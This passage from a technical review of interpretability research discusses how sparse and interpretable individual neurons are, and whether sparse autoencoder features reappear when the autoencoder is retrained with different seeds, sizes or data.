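The first result is weaker than it looks, for the same reasons as with SAE features. Random text provides easy negatives, and when firings are rare, even a 5 per cent error rate makes most predicted firings false alarms. The simulation result is more informative. The researchers remove the neuron, substitute simulated activations, and measure how much of the model's performance returns. Errors therefore matter more where the model depends on the neuron, whereas a correlation gives equal weight to activations that hardly affect the output.

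### How sparse the neurons are

The sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested it on 23, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, which is about 4,600 in each of the largest model's 62 layers. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 active features for an SAE, though an SAE with that many may raise the loss by a different amount.

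inneratom-ai also found that the figure of 7.8 per cent for Goodfire's model leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. With its neurons included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. If one ranks all the neurons together instead of layer by layer, 12 per cent is enough. Neurons in the other experts looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent to them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Some of the apparent clarity may therefore come from the sorting. The study has not yet checked this for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

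Even if a model uses many neurons on each token, only a small fraction of them may affect a particular behaviour. A circuit for that behaviour needs only those neurons, and Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons can be as sparse as circuits of SAE features.

### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron that fires on unrelated texts may still have the same effect each time. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted these vectors and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

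One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" in two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of when this neuron fires does not mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its effect on the output is easy to state. What an SAE feature fires on can also differ from what it promotes, as with the earlier feature that fires on business competition and promotes words about war.

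The 1 per cent figure concerns what a neuron contributes on a single occasion, so it is consistent with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. A neuron could support one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another, but never both at once. *NeuronScope* (2026) still describes polysemantic neurons as widespread. It separates each neuron's activations into several meanings before writing a description, and its descriptions predict activations better than those written in a single pass. This is compatible with the modes Tigges and colleagues found, although they consider most neurons to have one dominant mode.

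Neurons are a useful baseline for SAEs because they did fairly well in practical tests and, unlike SAEs, need no separate training run. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

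### What the neuron results imply for SAEs

These studies weaken an argument for SAEs that depended on neurons being almost impossible to interpret, but they do not show that SAE features are wrong. To show that a dictionary is more interpretable than neurons, researchers would now have to test both on the same model, with the same judge and the same effort spent on each description. The figures from 2023 and 2026 cannot replace that test, because the first set comes from a person rating units in a one-layer model and the second from agents experimenting on a model with 35 billion parameters. The same agents might also write better descriptions of SAE features.

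In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's conclusions are based on, and suggests testing the method on jailbreaks, nonsense and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. SAE descriptions need the same test, because a description that works on ordinary text may fail on such material, where unexpected behaviour is most likely.

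Understanding every neuron would still leave open what SAEs find in the residual stream, where many of the SAEs discussed so far operate. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in neurons, partly because the residual stream needs compression much more. If that is right, neurons could be interpretable one at a time even though the residual stream they write to holds more concepts than it has dimensions. SAEs would then have little to separate in the neurons but might still be needed for the residual stream.

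## Whether the same features return when the autoencoder is retrained

If a feature reflects something in the language model, a second SAE trained on the same model should learn it too. To test this, researchers train another SAE with a different random seed, dictionary size or set of texts, and count how many features of the first have a counterpart in the second.

### Matching features between two dictionaries

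The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers must first match the features of one SAE to those of the other. For two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, they usually compare the cosine similarity of the decoder directions. Activation vectors from different models are not directly comparable, so in that case they run both models on the same text and correlate the features' activations.

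The simplest rule gives each feature its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several features then share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the best one-to-one pairing, the kind on which the MCC is based. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the choice between the two made little difference. The threshold for counting a pair as a match matters more. Suppose that five features have these similarities to their partners (the figures are invented):

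| Feature | Decoder cosine | Encoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

When only decoder directions are compared, four of the five features match at a threshold of 0.6, three at 0.7, two at 0.8 and one at 0.9. When encoder directions must also pass, the counts are three, two, one and one. The measured overlap between the same two dictionaries therefore ranges from 20 to 80 per cent, depending on the threshold and on whether encoder directions are included.

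Most studies use a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 to match features between training runs. This is far above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction in a 768-dimensional space typically has a cosine of about 0.14. Matched features can still differ considerably, because at 0.7 only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

### Early evidence on both sides

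Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer language model on the same data from a different seed, trained an SAE on it, and looked for the feature whose activations best matched those of their original Arabic-script feature. Across 41 million tokens, the best match had a correlation of 0.91 with the original and was more precise at low activations. Their DNA and Hebrew features had matches at 0.92. They had picked these three features by hand, but across the whole dictionary the median correlation between a feature and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

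The logit weights agreed much less, with a correlation of 0.23 for the Arabic pair. Arabic tokens had high weights in both models, but the small weights of other tokens were nearly unrelated. The researchers attribute this to interference, so they also multiplied each activation by the logit weight of the token that came next. Features that fired on the same tokens usually agreed on this measure too, so they helped predict the same text.

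*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* gives less encouraging evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet. Of 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed for the SAE with one million features, seven had a related feature in the list for the SAE with 34 million. The 15 without one included features for phishing attacks, betrayal and political revolution.

A commenter objected that the published lists were not exhaustive, and was 80 per cent confident that a search of the full dictionary would find some of the missing features. The post's author conceded that this was plausible, but wondered how Anthropic had arrived at lists with such neatly matched pairs. The tally was also based on written descriptions and included loose matches, such as "villainous plots to take over the world" with "expressions of desire to seize power". Nobody compared the features' directions or activations, so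 the tally is weak evidence either way.

### How much the seed matters

Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between the two SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

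Among nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description got a detection score of 0.865, but the feature it was paired with in another SAE had almost nothing in common with it. The researchers conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activation vectors, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

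The shared fraction fell as dictionaries grew and as more features were active per token, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found the same difference on GPT-2. They call a feature stable if at least 95 per cent of retrained SAEs contain a match for it, and unstable if at most 5 per cent do:

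| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*, where they report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model. Their score is the MCC between two SAEs, which is an average of cosines, so 0.80 does not mean that 80% of the features return. For example, the five invented features above have an average decoder cosine of 0.70, but only two of them pass the test that Paulo and Belrose used.

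Training details can matter even more than the measure. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained TopK SAEs on the third layer of Pythia-70M from three seeds and found that fewer than 10 per cent of features had a decoder match above 0.7. On the same layer, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 64 per cent of features had a match in each of two other SAEs. Both papers used the same threshold, so the gap must come mostly from training, perhaps from dictionary size (16,384 features against 8,192) or the amount of text.

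Jedryszek and Crook then added a small penalty on the SAE's squared weights. The share of live features that passed the stricter test, which uses the encoder and decoder together, rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But at an L0 of 40 the penalty left only about 1,700 of the 16,384 features alive, so the number of shared features rose less sharply, from at most about 330 to about 600.

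The amount of training data also affects how many features return. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2.2 per cent of its features with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 28.9 per cent. The SAE trained on 50 million tokens was nonetheless close to the reference in reconstruction and on several SAEBench scores. Two SAEs can therefore do about equally well on the usual tests even when most of their features differ.

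Even these percentages may be too high as a measure of how often SAEs find the same features independently. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the feature has the same index in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights.

### Stable and unstable features

To find out which features return, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on the seventh layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. They gave each feature in one of these SAEs a score:

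reappearance rate = (other SAEs with a decoder direction at a cosine of at least 0.7) / 95

A stable feature has to return in at least 91 of the 95 other SAEs, and an unstable one in at most four. The two groups differ in several ways:

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Average density | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Descriptions containing "phrase" | 32% | 4% |
| Descriptions containing "substring" | 11% | 39% |
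| An example | The phrase "so as to" and similar constructions | The substring "Tor" at the start of words |

Stable features were also more likely to have a high average magnitude when they fired. The distribution of token entropy, which measures how widely a feature's firings are spread over tokens, had two peaks in both groups. The unstable features ranged from punctuation to fragments of words, and the stable ones from single words to concepts that many different words can express. Overall, unstable features fired on a narrower range of tokens.

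Perfect description scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. The difference in description quality may be smaller than this suggests, because each feature was tested on only 14 passages. If the judging model were right 90 per cent of the time for every stable feature and 80 per cent for every unstable one, it would get all 14 passages right for 23 per cent of stable features and 4 per cent of unstable ones, a ratio of about five.

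Stable features also contributed more to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues set some stable features to zero and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, to make up for the unstable features' lower density. Removing the stable features did far more damage to both explained variance and the model's next-token predictions. With longer training, the unstable share fell early on and then levelled off at about 8 per cent, even with ten billion tokens.

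Density alone is a weak predictor of whether a feature will return. When Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single training run, density gave an AUC of only 0.61. The best single predictor, at 0.82, was a feature's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Features in crowded regions returned more often than isolated ones, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be the easiest to find again.

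In a crowded region, a feature might pass the threshold by matching the wrong neighbour, so Lim and colleagues checked whether matched features fire on the same tokens. The activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. A stable feature's counterpart therefore usually detects the same thing, though the researchers note that this does not show it has the same effect on the model's output.

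### When a subspace returns without its features

An unstable feature may disappear because the new SAE has divided up the same part of the activation space differently. Suppose that one SAE learns the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and another learns

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3).

No feature in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so none of the features return at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. If this space were a small part of a much larger one, we could say the subspace had returned even though its features had not.

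Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for almost as much of a second SAE's unstable features as the second SAE's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features by their decoder directions also worked nearly as well on other SAEs.

They then showed that this can happen even when every true feature has its own direction. In synthetic data with 32 dimensions, they gave 80 ground-truth features ordinary directions and confined another 20 to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane contains too many feature directions for an SAE to identify which of them made up a given vector.

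GPT-2's unstable features are much less confined than that. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they occupy, was about 65 per cent of the full 768, compared with 81 per cent for stable features. A subspace of about 500 dimensions would contain 65 per cent of a random vector's squared length by chance, so it is less striking when such a subspace returns after retraining than when a plane does. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

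### Whether larger dictionaries converge

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that much of the variation between SAEs is what one would expect if true features exist. They suppose that every activation vector is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very long list. A dictionary of limited size has to leave most of the list out, and they prove that a well-trained one still recovers the most common atoms. If p_i is the share of texts in which atom i is active, and T(m) is the sum of these shares for all but the m most common atoms, then a dictionary of m features recovers atom i whenever

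p_i ≥ C × T(m)

for some constant C. If the prevalence of the atoms falls as 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the number of atoms guaranteed grows with the square root of m. A dictionary 16 times as large would be sure to recover only four times as many, though in simulations SAEs recovered far more than the guarantee.

The theory makes three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features:

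| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many features of a small SAE return in every larger one | About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in each of five larger SAEs |
| SAEs trained on different texts share the features common in both | 26–59% of directions matched, against at most 15% for principal components |
| Large SAEs have features for both a general concept and its special cases | Features detected word prefixes, places and species best, on average, in the two largest sizes |

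Third, Peng and colleagues predict that general features lost as dictionaries grow will return in still larger ones. This differs from the usual picture of feature splitting, in which specific features replace general ones as dictionaries grow. In an SAE with 512 features, one feature for words beginning with "a" fired on 96 per cent of those beginning with "ab". The share fell to 24 per cent with 2,048 features and was back at 95 per cent with 131,072.

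But the larger SAEs also had a higher L0 (the number of active features per text), with 128 in the largest and 32 in the smallest. When the researchers raised L0 to 128 in the smaller SAEs, the dip disappeared. Too low an L0 may therefore have caused the splitting, and dictionary size may have had little effect.

These results are compatible with the finding that larger dictionaries agree less from seed to seed. As a dictionary grows, the number of common features that return every time can rise even as their share of the dictionary falls, because most of the other features are rare and do not return. For example, 70 per cent of 4,096 features is about 2,900, which is only 2 per cent of a dictionary of 131,072. The lower density of unstable features is consistent with this explanation, but the weak predictions that Lim and colleagues got from density suggest that prevalence is only part of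 it.

The theory also has conditions that may not hold in a language model. It requires the directions of any small set of atoms to be clearly independent, which 20 features in one plane are not. It also requires an L0 close to the true number of active atoms, which nobody knows. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, raising L0 helped keep general features, but in those by Gerasimov and colleagues, it made features less reproducible.

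Peng and colleagues studied two embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text. Most SAEs in the other studies take as input a vector for each token, from partway through a model that predicts the next token. The researchers suggest testing the residual stream next. Until someone does, the 70 per cent figure should not be assumed to hold for SAEs like those for Claude or Gemma.

### What a match adds to the evidence

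Comparing features across seeds can expose failures that other scores miss. The soft-frozen dictionaries from the last section did well on causal editing even though each direction stayed close to its random start. If two such features from different seeds had the largest learned component allowed, 0.6, along the same direction, and their random parts were unrelated, their cosine would be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, far too low to pass the usual test.

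Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, although descriptions of the features could still score highly. A feature that returns across many seeds is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the autoencoder's starting weights, and in this comparison stability was better evidence of learned structure than a high-scoring description.

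A feature's return after retraining is weaker evidence that the SAE has divided the activation vector correctly, because every run has the same training objective and can produce the same error. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the seed, so a feature for words beginning with S could return each time and fail to fire on the same S words. The standard ReLU design was the most reproducible in GPT-2, yet it came last on absorption and reconstruction in SAEBench. In the studies by Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues, the SAEs also saw the same data in the same order, which probably makes matches more common.

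A feature that does not return after retraining may still describe the model accurately. The Supreme Court feature is easy to recognise in the SAE that has it, and another SAE may represent the same information with a different set of directions. However, researchers cannot carry the feature's label over to a new SAE, or treat the feature's absence there as a sign that the model lacks the concept.
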